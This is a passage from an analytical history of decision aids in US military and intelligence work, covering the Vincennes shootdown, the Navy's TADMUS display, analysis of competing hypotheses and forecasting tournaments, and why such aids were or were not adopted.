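On 3 July 1988, a month after the Army published Klein's report, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was chasing Iranian gunboats in Iran's territorial waters, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

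The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the crew's errors from the ship's data tapes. One operator picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Another operator later reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the tapes show that it climbed throughout. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed these reports on without looking at his own screen, which showed the correct altitude. The captain's large display could not show changing altitudes.

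Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting the gunboats with one of his two guns jammed. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The head of Central Command thought the false reports that it was descending might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that they were decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked.

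Navy medical officers suggested that the second operator had unconsciously altered what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had read out falling distances and his listeners had mistaken them for altitudes. In either case, the crew had recognised a familiar threat that was not there. Unlike the lieutenant, who stopped when the house fire behaved oddly, they continued despite evidence against their judgment.

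The tapes are also a rare check on what people remember after a crisis. At least three of the crew recalled that the aircraft was at 7,000 to 7,800 feet when the missiles hit, but it was at 13,500 feet. One of them had apparently remembered a reading from 33 seconds later, when the wreck was falling into the sea. They gave these accounts within about three weeks. Klein's officers were mostly recalling their thoughts rather than instrument readings, but their memories could have merged events in the same way.

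A Bayesian aid would have helped only if it had drawn its data directly from the ship's sensors. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, and the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If each report had a likelihood ratio of 4, a program that treated the four as independent would have multiplied the odds of an attack by 256. The captain most needed an accurate altitude where he could see it, and the investigators concluded that he might not have fired had he relied only on the ship's computer system.

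### The Navy's programme and its display

The investigators recommended research on stress aboard modern warships, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for better displays. Psychologists also testified before Congress. *Peril for Pilots* (Squires, 1988) reports that Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan told the House Armed Services Committee that training could reduce many errors of this kind, and that people under stress may treat others' judgments as fact. Interviews like Klein's depend on people reporting their own thinking accurately, and Nisbett was also a leading critic of the idea that they can.

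The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, had earlier monitored ARPA's work on decision aids. In 1989 about 30 researchers who studied decisions in natural settings met to compare their findings. Their approach became known as naturalistic decision making.

One part of the Navy programme produced a display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, based the display's design on studies of how such officers work. When officers assessed a situation, 87 percent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to past experience, and 12 percent involved building a story to explain the events. They chose 94 percent of their actions by recognising which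 tactic applied. They also made mistakes familiar from the Vincennes, confusing one aircraft with another, remembering a climbing aircraft as descending, and holding on to their first assessment regardless of later information.

The designers wanted the display to support officers' thinking without replacing it. Each part had its own purpose:

| Part | What it showed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Speed, altitude and identification data for one aircraft or ship | Quick reference |
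| Track profile | Its altitude and distance over time, with the range of its weapons and the ship's | Recognising what it is doing |
| Response manager | Planned actions on a timeline, marked when complete | Recalling the usual tactics |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against it being a threat, and the assumptions behind each view | Building and testing a story |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares for how closely it resembled known threats | Matching patterns |
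| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent aircraft and ships in order, with new events | Preventing fixation on one of them |

The system kept some features of formal aids. A simple algorithm ranked the contacts by priority, and the system calculated a threat assessment for each one. The part that set out the evidence for and against each assessment also resembled the lists that the CIA's Bayesian analysts had compiled.

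Eight experienced teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside its usual equipment and two without it. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. They did not do so late, when the contacts may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. The display made no difference to how often they issued warnings. Captains and weapons officers rated its usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7.

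These results are encouraging and come from the right kind of user, but they don't test the theory behind the display. The teams might have benefited simply from having more information on a screen, and the researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately. Officers disliked the coloured squares, the part most plainly based on pattern matching, and the designers dropped them. The officers did think the evidence list would help prevent teams from firing on neutral aircraft, the error that had prompted the programme, but the published results don't include how often teams did this.

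### The case against formal aids

Klein and his colleagues thought that aids based on decision analysis required information that commanders could not provide. One fire officer in their study ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. He could not have described the feeling to someone who had never walked on such a roof, let alone estimated how the probability of collapse varied with how spongy the roof felt. Intelligence analysts had made much the same complaint about likelihood ratios, so the objection applies well beyond firefighting.

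They also argued that listing options, weighting criteria and scoring everything takes too long. They cited two experiments in which people trained in analytical methods made better decisions when they had enough time, but not when they were rushed. This is a good argument against asking a captain for numbers when a missile threat is minutes away, but it is much weaker for the officers who spent several hours on the Lebanon evacuation, or for CIA analysts estimating the chance of war over the next 30 days. An aid can also be fast if experts supply the numbers beforehand, as Johnson and Halpin had arranged.

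The third objection was that aids and the training that goes with them replace the skill they should support. If commanders decide well by recognising situations, teaching them to compare options may take time away from learning to see what matters. Klein and his colleagues predicted that under time pressure people would ignore aids that offered options, or do worse with them, and would benefit from aids that clarified the situation. The Navy's test supports the prediction about aids that clarify the situation, but it did not include an aid that compared options. There is separate evidence that people become less vigilant when a program is in charge, but the crew of the Vincennes ignored accurate data from a computer and trusted one another.

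### When rules do better than experts

Psychologists had been comparing experts with simple rules since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, and found that statistical formulas predicted better in almost every one. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a later review of 136 studies, mainly in medicine and psychology. The experts had often done their jobs for years. The rule did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

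Researchers could fit most of these rules to records of what had happened to earlier patients, but they had no records of Soviet attacks to use for warning aids. A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg is closer to the idea behind PIP. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from 11 personality scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician from that clinician's own past judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a formula weights the scores the same way every time and a person does not. This supports letting people supply the judgment and a rule apply it. However, Goldberg's clinicians saw the same 11 kinds of score for every patient, while the evidence available to a warning staff is different each time.

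Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Fire commanders meet both conditions at ordinary fires but not at a burning oil depot. The Vincennes crew had trained extensively, but few sailors had ever had to tell an airliner from a fighter during a battle.

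Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier survey of professions that lists photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Identifying military units from photographs, Schweitzer's best case for Bayes' theorem, is therefore also a task that experts learn to do well unaided. Analysts trying to predict a war lack the feedback that builds intuition, but they also lack the body of similar cases that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for a good algorithm, so a formula may not do better than the analysts' poor intuition.

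"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise," a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, identified two conditions in which algorithms clearly beat people: when the cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and when the task is so predictable that people err mainly through inattention. Reading whether an aircraft is climbing is a task of the second kind. The revised Navy display showed this with an arrow, and adding the arrow required no theory of expertise.

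Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about why organisations resist formal aids, including decision analysis. Kahneman tended to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, and Klein as a reason to doubt the methods. Both liked Klein's "premortem", which structures people's judgment without requiring numerical estimates. A project team imagines that its plan has failed, and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

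### Whether the new aids did better

If earlier aids failed mainly because they fit poorly with how experts think, ships should have adopted the Navy's display more readily. There is little sign that they did. The display was still a prototype in 1996, and Schmorrow was still testing how easy it was to use in September 1998 (*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*). No known record shows it in routine use across the fleet. The programme also produced a self-paced training system, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe, but it is unclear how widely crews used it.

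The Navy did deploy a limited version of another aid from the same period on Aegis warships like the Vincennes. Sylvester, Konstanzer and colleagues describe the prototype, begun in 1993, in *Aegis Anti-Air Warfare Tactical Decision Aids*. It grew out of work on radar simulation and on how the environment affects radar. Engineers can check calculations of radar performance against measurements at sea, whereas the TADMUS display dealt with the intentions of an aircraft's crew.

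The naturalistic school cannot have caused the decline of the earlier aids, because most of that decline had already happened. ARPA's trial at European Command, DIA's use of percentages and the CIA's Bayesian trials had apparently all ended by about 1980. Klein began his interviews in 1985. He and his colleagues gave military sponsors a respectable explanation for a failure they already knew about, and a different kind of research to pay for. The Army Research Institute was still funding Klein's work in 1996.

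This may have made a revival of formal aids for command less likely, though there is no direct evidence that sponsors rejected such a project because of it. Decision analysis continued unchanged in procurement, where nobody had to decide in under a minute.

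## Structured techniques and forecasting contests after 2001

The aids of the 1970s disappeared from intelligence work before anyone could show that they improved judgment. Better evidence might not have saved them, judging by what happened to later aids. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the US intelligence agencies promoted structured techniques with hardly any evidence that they worked. The agencies also paid for forecasting contests that scored every prediction, and the results were good. Officials wrote the structured techniques into a directive, but the contests remained a minor part of the agencies' work.

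### Techniques in a directive

A structured analytic technique is a set procedure for thinking through an intelligence problem, often without numbers. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their argument and ask how each might be wrong. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue rival cases. In a "what if" analysis, analysts suppose an unwelcome event has happened and work out what could have led to it.

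Such organised dissent was an old idea. After the agencies failed to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby asked for a formal "challenge mechanism" in intelligence analysis. Marchio reports that the staff who studied the proposal in 1974 interviewed the managers it would affect. The versions these managers found most acceptable were generally those "least likely to have a real impact", and the plan was never carried out.

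Congress returned to the subject in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) write in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that this law made structured techniques mandatory. In the passages Marchio quotes, however, Congress asked the new Director of National Intelligence only to encourage sound methods and to have analysts examine alternative conclusions. The explicit instruction came in 2007, when Directive 203 told analysts to use appropriate structured techniques "routinely". Evaluators then graded finished reports against the directive's standards.

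The agencies trained thousands of analysts in the techniques without first testing whether they worked. Richards Heuer, who had run the CIA's methods division in the 1970s, and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to address a known error in thinking and appears to reduce that error. Face validity is a reason to try a technique, but Edwards's argument for PIP was equally plausible, and later experiments on PIP gave mixed results.

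### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses. He designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, which must exclude one another.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, rate how well the item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
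4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Step 5 is the most questionable. Mandel and his co-authors use a set of ratings to show why. The reports attached to the ratings here are invented.

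| Report | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals set up | 2 | 0 |
| Ammunition moved forward | 2 | 0 |
| Leave cancelled | 2 | 1 |
| Reservists called up | 2 | 0 |
| Merchant ships not recalled | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

The technique ranks an exercise as more likely, although four of the five reports fit an attack better. Suppose each of those four is twice as probable before an attack as before an exercise, and the fifth is half as probable. If the reports are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of an attack by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8.

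Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But a claim that Iran is building a nuclear weapon concerns a particular case, and a single report will rarely refute it outright.

The technique also has no step for estimating how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived, and its instructions do not define "consistent". An analyst might take the word to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. The British Ministry of Defence's handbook uses the first meaning, but its analysts then score every item from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. Two analysts can therefore do different calculations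 and both call them analysis of competing hypotheses.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The fullest test on working analysts took place at a British intelligence organisation. Mandel and colleagues report its results, as do Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. The 50 analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. A random half received half a day's training in analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked.

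They had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man (such as his age group and languages), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The question had a correct answer, unlike most intelligence questions. If the facts are independent, the probabilities are 0.46 for the Conda tribe, 0.31 for Dengo, 0.15 for Bango and 0.08 for Acanda.

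| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The technique made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful but did not make their answers more accurate. Neither group did well compared with guessing, which would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time.

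The population shares change the best answer in this task. On the 12 facts alone, Bayes' theorem puts Acanda slightly ahead of Conda, by 0.36 to 0.33. Conda becomes the best answer only because it is six times as large. Warning analysts face the same problem, because attacks are rare and an analyst who forgets this will raise too many alarms. The test is therefore relevant to their work, although a defender of the technique could call it unfair for penalising exactly what the technique leaves out.

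Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed step 5 as written. Most sensibly added up the supporting evidence as well. The experiment therefore tests the technique as newly trained analysts use it, rather than as Heuer designed it. With 25 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Earlier experiments were smaller, and few measured accuracy. In a 2004 study at the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor, the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no intelligence background. Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research in 2017 and nevertheless concluded that the technique was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible. Mandel and his co-authors reject this conclusion, and the small samples and inconsistent results support their view.

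They had more success with arithmetic applied after the analysts had finished. A computer changed each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 1. For example, estimates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so each loses 0.05. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected figures reduced it to 0.09. Averaging only two or three analysts' figures produced most of that second gain. Part of the gain is mechanical, because averaging random numbers also reduced their error. But averaging also helped the analysts' estimates rank the tribes correctly, which it did not do for random numbers. As in PIP, people supplied the judgments and a machine combined them, but the analysts had no extra work.

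### How often analysts used the techniques

Heuer admitted in 2009 that even at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the most authoritative estimates, the use of structured techniques was "the exception not the rule". Coulthart studied the State Department's intelligence bureau and wrote that, despite all the training, there was no solid evidence on how often or why analysts used the techniques.

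In a 2017 RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce looked for signs of the techniques in three small samples of finished reports.

| Sample | Reports | Reports showing a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
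| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Ten of these 18 reports used alternative scenarios, and none visibly used analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts may have used it in their research without mentioning it. Marchio, who evaluated intelligence reports for 11 years, learned from interviews that this sometimes happened. But nearly all the CIA assessments had a note describing the analysts' methods, so Artner and his co-authors thought unmentioned use was unlikely in most of them.

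They judged that the reports that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and generally separated assumptions from conclusions better. The first finding is almost guaranteed, since a report built on alternative scenarios has to discuss several outcomes. Nobody checked whether the reports proved more accurate. Almost all the analysts and managers they interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for short reports with tight deadlines. Supporters replied that using the techniques early could save time later in editing and coordination, which is plausible but also untested. No agency routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

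The 2015 revision of Directive 203 introduced the common scale of likelihood phrases and dropped the instruction to use structured techniques. Marchio, who led the revision, explains that one reason was how evaluators graded reports. Analysts had come to believe that simply including a technique could earn them a higher score for considering alternatives, which encouraged them to "check the box". The change removed a bad incentive, but it was not a response to evidence that the techniques failed, and training in them continued.

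### DARPA's market in political events

The first major attempt at scored forecasting after 2001 ended before it produced a forecast. In 2003 DARPA was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, an online exchange for contracts on political, military and economic developments in the Middle East. A contract might pay one dollar if an event occurred by a certain date. This is Edwards's practical test of a subjective probability, with a market setting the price. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the designers, also wanted to let people bet on combinations of events, so that prices would show how one development might affect another.

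On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced DARPA's Policy Analysis Market as a government betting parlour for terrorism. Its website had mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as a possible subject for bets. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and DARPA kept nothing from it. Trading had not begun, so the market's accuracy played no part in the decision.

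Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that opponents of DARPA's market thought it immoral to bet on national security and feared that the market could help terrorists. Some of its defenders replied that forecasts would be reliable only if traders risked real money. Servan-Schreiber became convinced that this was wrong when he and his colleagues compared a play-money market with a real-money one at the time, over a season of American football games, and found them about equally accurate. He has made his living from prediction markets, and results from football may not carry over to war, but the finding suggests that DARPA could have avoided the main objection by using play money, with little loss of accuracy. The objection remains reasonable for real-money markets. Project On Government Oversight's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security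 Risk* warns that commercial markets now give people a reason to trade on military information for personal gain.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' office for high-risk research, avoided money. In 2011 it began a four-year tournament in which five research teams submitted daily probabilities on questions about world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Each question had a deadline and an indisputable answer.

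IARPA scored the teams by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the same measure that showed how much accuracy was lost when "probable" replaced 60 and 80 percent. This measure is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. (The tournament's version counted both answers to a yes-or-no question, which doubled each score.) Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 90 percent, or hedges and says 50, his expected score rises to 0.25.

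The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. About an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent, and working in teams also helped. After each year, the project put the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters into separate teams of "superforecasters", who generally stayed ahead in later years.

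The project gave more weight to people with good records and then often made the combined forecast more extreme. One simple way is to square the odds. An average forecast of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. The reasoning is that people who each know something different should together be more confident than any one of them. If they all read the same newspaper, the adjustment overstates the evidence, just as PIP did when it counted one message twice. Intelligence analysts' forecasts may need a similar correction. Mandel and his co-authors cite research in which analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and making them more extreme removed much of the error.

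IARPA wanted each team to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that Tetlock's project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. It also beat the other teams by 30 to 70 percent, and IARPA dropped them after two years. These figures come from the winner, but IARPA ran the tournament and could check them all. The evidence is far better than any for the structured techniques, though it covers only questions with clear answers, most of which were due within a year.

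### The analysts' own market

The tournament used public volunteers, so it could not show whether the approach would work inside the agencies. The intelligence community could test that with a separate project, an internal prediction market it opened on its classified network in 2010. Employees with security clearances traded on world events for points instead of money.

Stastny and Lehner compared this market with ordinary intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018). Most reports gave no numbers, so analysts estimated the probabilities implied by the wording. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to what happened than these estimates. Some of the reports' error may have come from analysts misreading them, but a policymaker would have the same difficulty.

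The market also lost to the Good Judgment Project, whose best method was about a third more accurate on questions that both had forecast. Much of that advantage seems to have come from better ways of combining forecasts, because the project's own prediction market, which used ordinary volunteers, did only about as well as the analysts' market. The result therefore doesn't prove the common claim that amateurs using public news forecast better than professionals with classified information.

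### After the contests

The internal market closed in 2020, and the agencies did not make scored probabilities a regular part of their reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later urged an incoming administration to have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. It recommended presenting any new programme as a complement to traditional analysis and paying attention to incentives within and between agencies. Britain started its own internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. A year later *The Economist* reported that the platform had about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments.

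In the United States, the work moved outside the agencies. The University of Maryland's INFER platform replaced Georgetown University's Foretell, and RAND took over INFER in 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) stated the RAND Forecasting Initiative's goal of becoming the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US government policy questions. RAND (2025) still described the programme in those terms in May 2025, but the programme has since ended and its website is now a read-only archive. Several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public had contributed forecasts, which RAND used in its research and policy analysis.

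The agencies therefore made structured techniques compulsory on weak evidence of accuracy, but did not bring scored forecasting into routine use despite strong evidence. Most structured techniques did not come into routine use under the 2007 order either, though they gained a lasting place in training, handbooks and descriptions of good practice. Agencies also want more from a method than accuracy. A policymaker may learn more from three well-argued scenarios than from a probability of 0.3, and the tournament did not test whether better probabilities lead to better decisions.

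Marchio's account of current practice suggests that the agencies are no better able to judge new methods than before. The office that evaluates the quality of their reports has lost many staff since 2005, and some agencies have resisted its work. The newest tools are artificial intelligence systems, which Directive 505 has covered since January 2025. Agencies must design and use these systems so that staff can still meet Directive 203's standards, and must normally tell recipients when one has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Marchio thinks the most important lesson of the 1970s is that agencies should demonstrate a tool's value before promoting it.

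RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that aligning forecasting methods more closely with structured techniques would improve analysts' judgments about the future. This might make forecasting more familiar to analysts, but it would improve on current practice only if someone also checked the forecasts against outcomes.

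## Which explanations of slow adoption fit the cases

The Marine Corps kept its readiness model for decades without proof that high-scoring battalions fought better, while the intelligence agencies made only marginal use of scored forecasting despite strong evidence for it. A good explanation of slow adoption has to account for both. The table compares the main cases on the points where the rival explanations differ.

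| Task | Time available | Do decisions recur? | Can anyone score the outcomes? | Who wanted the aid | Who bore the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing threats (PIP) | Minutes to days | Real attacks almost never | In some simulations | Psychologists and Air Force laboratories | Experts judging every report | Experiments only |
| Estimating the chance of war (CIA) | Days | Same question, rare event | Yes, but no war came | Colby and the methodology staffs | Analysts | Long trial, over by about 1980 |
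| Putting percentages in reports (DIA) | Moments per judgment | Constantly | Yes, but DIA did so inconsistently | Pentagon officials and DIA's directors | Analysts | Routine use for one to three years |
| Advising commanders (European Command) | Hours to weeks | Rarely in the same form | Rarely | ARPA, then some staff officers | Staff officers | Trial, later use uncertain |
| Comparing crisis options (R-SCREEN) | Hours | Rarely in the same form | Rarely | Mainly the developers | Staff officers | The Joint Operations Division did not adopt it |
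| Choosing equipment | Months | Similar stages, new equipment | Partly, once equipment exists | Task forces and programme managers | The same officials, with consultants | Repeated studies by consultants |
| Measuring readiness (Marine Corps) | Scheduled in advance | Yes | Against set standards, not in war | The Marine Corps | Evaluators and units | Routine use for decades |
| Dividing a budget (Marine Corps) | A planning round | Yes | No | Headquarters | Equipment sponsors and a panel | Extensive use, with consultants' support |
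| Air defence at sea (Navy display) | Minutes | Often in training, rarely in battle | In a simulator | The Navy, after the Vincennes | Crews learning a new display | Prototype |
| Structured techniques after 2001 | Hours to days | Yes | Yes, but agencies seldom checked | Congress and agency leaders | Analysts | Official instruction, limited use |
| Scored forecasting after 2010 | Days to a year | Yes | Yes | IARPA and other intelligence sponsors | Volunteers and analysts | Tournament ended, internal market closed |

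Decision analysis took hold in three tasks (equipment, readiness and budgets), all of which used multi-attribute scoring. Only the readiness model is known to have stayed in routine use for a long time.

### Proof and visible benefit

Lack of evidence is a weak explanation for slow adoption, because the aids that lasted had no better evidence than those that didn't. An aid takes up staff time, so a sensible manager wants evidence that it improves decisions, and in the 1970s there was little. But the Army kept scoring radios even though it could not compare its choice with the one it would have made without scoring. The structured techniques and the forecasting contests fit this explanation even less well. Business schools and consulting firms also took up decision analysis without waiting for proof.

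The aids that lasted had benefits that users could see quickly. Marine officials could tell from a few inspections whether the model saved effort, but readers of the CIA's Bayesian reports could not have found out whether the reports gave better warning unless a war broke out. Proof of an aid's benefits may still matter later, when the aid loses its sponsor, as DIA's percentages did, and someone asks why the work should continue.

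Martin Tolcott had monitored ARPA's programme for the Office of Naval Research. He later reviewed some 35 years of military decision aids in a paper that Collyer (1992) published in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, and still listed better ways of judging decisions as a major need. He doubted that a standard technique was possible, but thought researchers could at least agree on criteria.

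### Time and the form of the work

Tolcott thought decision analysis suited long-range planning, where the judgments in a model stay valid for some time. In a battle, probabilities change by the hour, and the value of an objective may too. He also thought the method required unnatural judgments, because commanders consider how likely events are and what outcomes are worth but seldom put numbers on either.

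The Army's TACVAL program applied multi-attribute scoring to tactics. A commander entered possible courses of action, weights and ratings, and the program ranked the options. Tolcott expected commanders to use such an aid in combat rarely if ever, although the Army War College had used a similar one for teaching. The radio study used essentially the same method, so something else must explain the difference between the two cases, and time is an obvious candidate. However, Tolcott's expectation was a judgment rather than the result of a trial.

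Some aids work at high speed. Tolcott reported that programs based on Bayes' theorem had classified targets effectively, and he described applications in submarine hunting and air defence. These programs take much of their evidence from sensors, so an officer does not have to estimate a likelihood ratio for every contact. The Navy's Joint Operational Tactical System calculated how close two ships would pass, where one could intercept another, and how weather would affect radar. Tolcott thought aids that make calculations like these were the most likely to spread in combat. The obstacle in a crisis is therefore more the need to supply many judgments by hand than the use of a formula. Even the target classifiers have a weakness, because the user may find the model hard to change if a sensor deteriorates or the enemy changes tactics.

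Poor fit with the pace of work explains the command cases well but the intelligence cases badly. The CIA's analysts had days to make their estimates, and a DIA analyst needed only a moment to write a percentage. In intelligence, the aids fit the form of the reports less well than the pace of the work. Heuer expected the "narrative essay" to remain the main form as long as policymakers asked questions such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito's death. But a percentage fits easily into an essay, so the form of the reports does not explain why DIA stopped using percentages.

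### Who does the work and who gains

An aid is easier to accept if it replaces work that people already do. The Marine Corps had to inspect its battalions and settle a budget anyway, and the radio task force had to justify its choice. But the CIA's analysts took part in the Bayesian rounds on top of their normal reporting, and most of the benefit, if there was any, went to policymakers.

This difference separates the lasting cases from most of the others, including the structured techniques. It also helps explain why analysts who had praised the CIA's projects seldom took up the methods on their own, since a project can be interesting once but too much work to repeat every month.

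DIA's percentages are the awkward exception. They needed very little labour, yet they disappeared. Extra work cannot be the whole explanation.

### Numbers that protect and numbers that expose

Officials sometimes need vague language because it lets offices with different views agree on a text and leaves a commander free to change course without contradicting himself. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that decision theory assumes an actor with consistent beliefs and values, and that this assumption is "obviously false" for complex organisations. They argued that organisations should use the theory to reconcile their conflicting beliefs and values. That would help the organisation as a whole, but an office that expects to lose the argument has little reason to cooperate.

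Rex Brown, a decision analyst who had worked on the Navy's aids at Decisions and Designs, met this problem as a consultant. The Navy once asked his firm to help Congress choose between aircraft carriers and bombers, but lost interest when he insisted on publishing the findings whatever they were. He later advised the Department of Energy on dividing research money for a proposed nuclear waste site. New evidence led him to recommend more work on radioactive gas and less on contaminated water, but the organisations that shared the existing budget blocked the change. Brown's account is one-sided, but both clients had good reason to fear a result they could not control.

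Multi-attribute scoring exposes priorities too, but it succeeded, probably because it also protects the people who use it. If a panel gives armour a weight of 0.5 and the vehicle later disappoints, nobody can tell from that whether the weight should have been 0.4. An analyst's percentages lack this protection because they can be compared with what happened. Brown said that much of his consulting was justifying or communicating choices, and that regulators regularly used such models to defend controversial rulings in court.

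Exposure fits DIA's percentages and scored forecasting, the two cases that time and labour explain least well, but the evidence about motives is thin. No known document shows that DIA's analysts were worried about blame, and some of the CIA's analysts liked seeing their names on the Bayesian reports. The explanation is plausible because it fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Sponsors and successors

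The departures of Colby, Ellsworth and Wilson help explain when the CIA's and DIA's efforts declined, but not why other aids lasted. The Marine Corps readiness model must have lost its original supporters too, as officers changed posts. By then it was part of a required inspection, so the next officer inherited both the task and the method.

The structured techniques had the opposite problem, with official support that did not depend on one person but little visible use. A sponsor can get an aid into an organisation, and an order can keep it officially in place, but neither makes it worth an analyst's time.

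### Brown's case against the developers

Brown thought that analysts like himself deserved much of the blame. He had been a junior member of the Harvard team that turned decision analysis into a working method, and after Decisions and Designs he worked at his own company, Decision Science Consortium. In *The Operation Was a Success but the Patient Died* (2005), he argued that analysts often care more about the analysis than about what the decision maker needs. Their work may be technically sound but ignore important knowledge, make unrealistic assumptions or answer the wrong question. The middlemen who employ the analysts can make this worse, because they may have financial or other interests of their own. Brown advised decision makers to take more control of the analysis and, if necessary, to bypass the middlemen.

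His plainest example was an old project for Ford in Britain. Ford suspected that it had too many parts depots in the south-east of England and hired an operational research group from the London School of Economics. The group built a sophisticated transport model and recommended closing three of the seven depots. Ford closed them, and lorries were soon circling the remaining four, waiting for space. The analysts had calculated each depot's capacity by multiplying its length, width and height, but depots can't be filled to the roof, as any stock controller could have told them.

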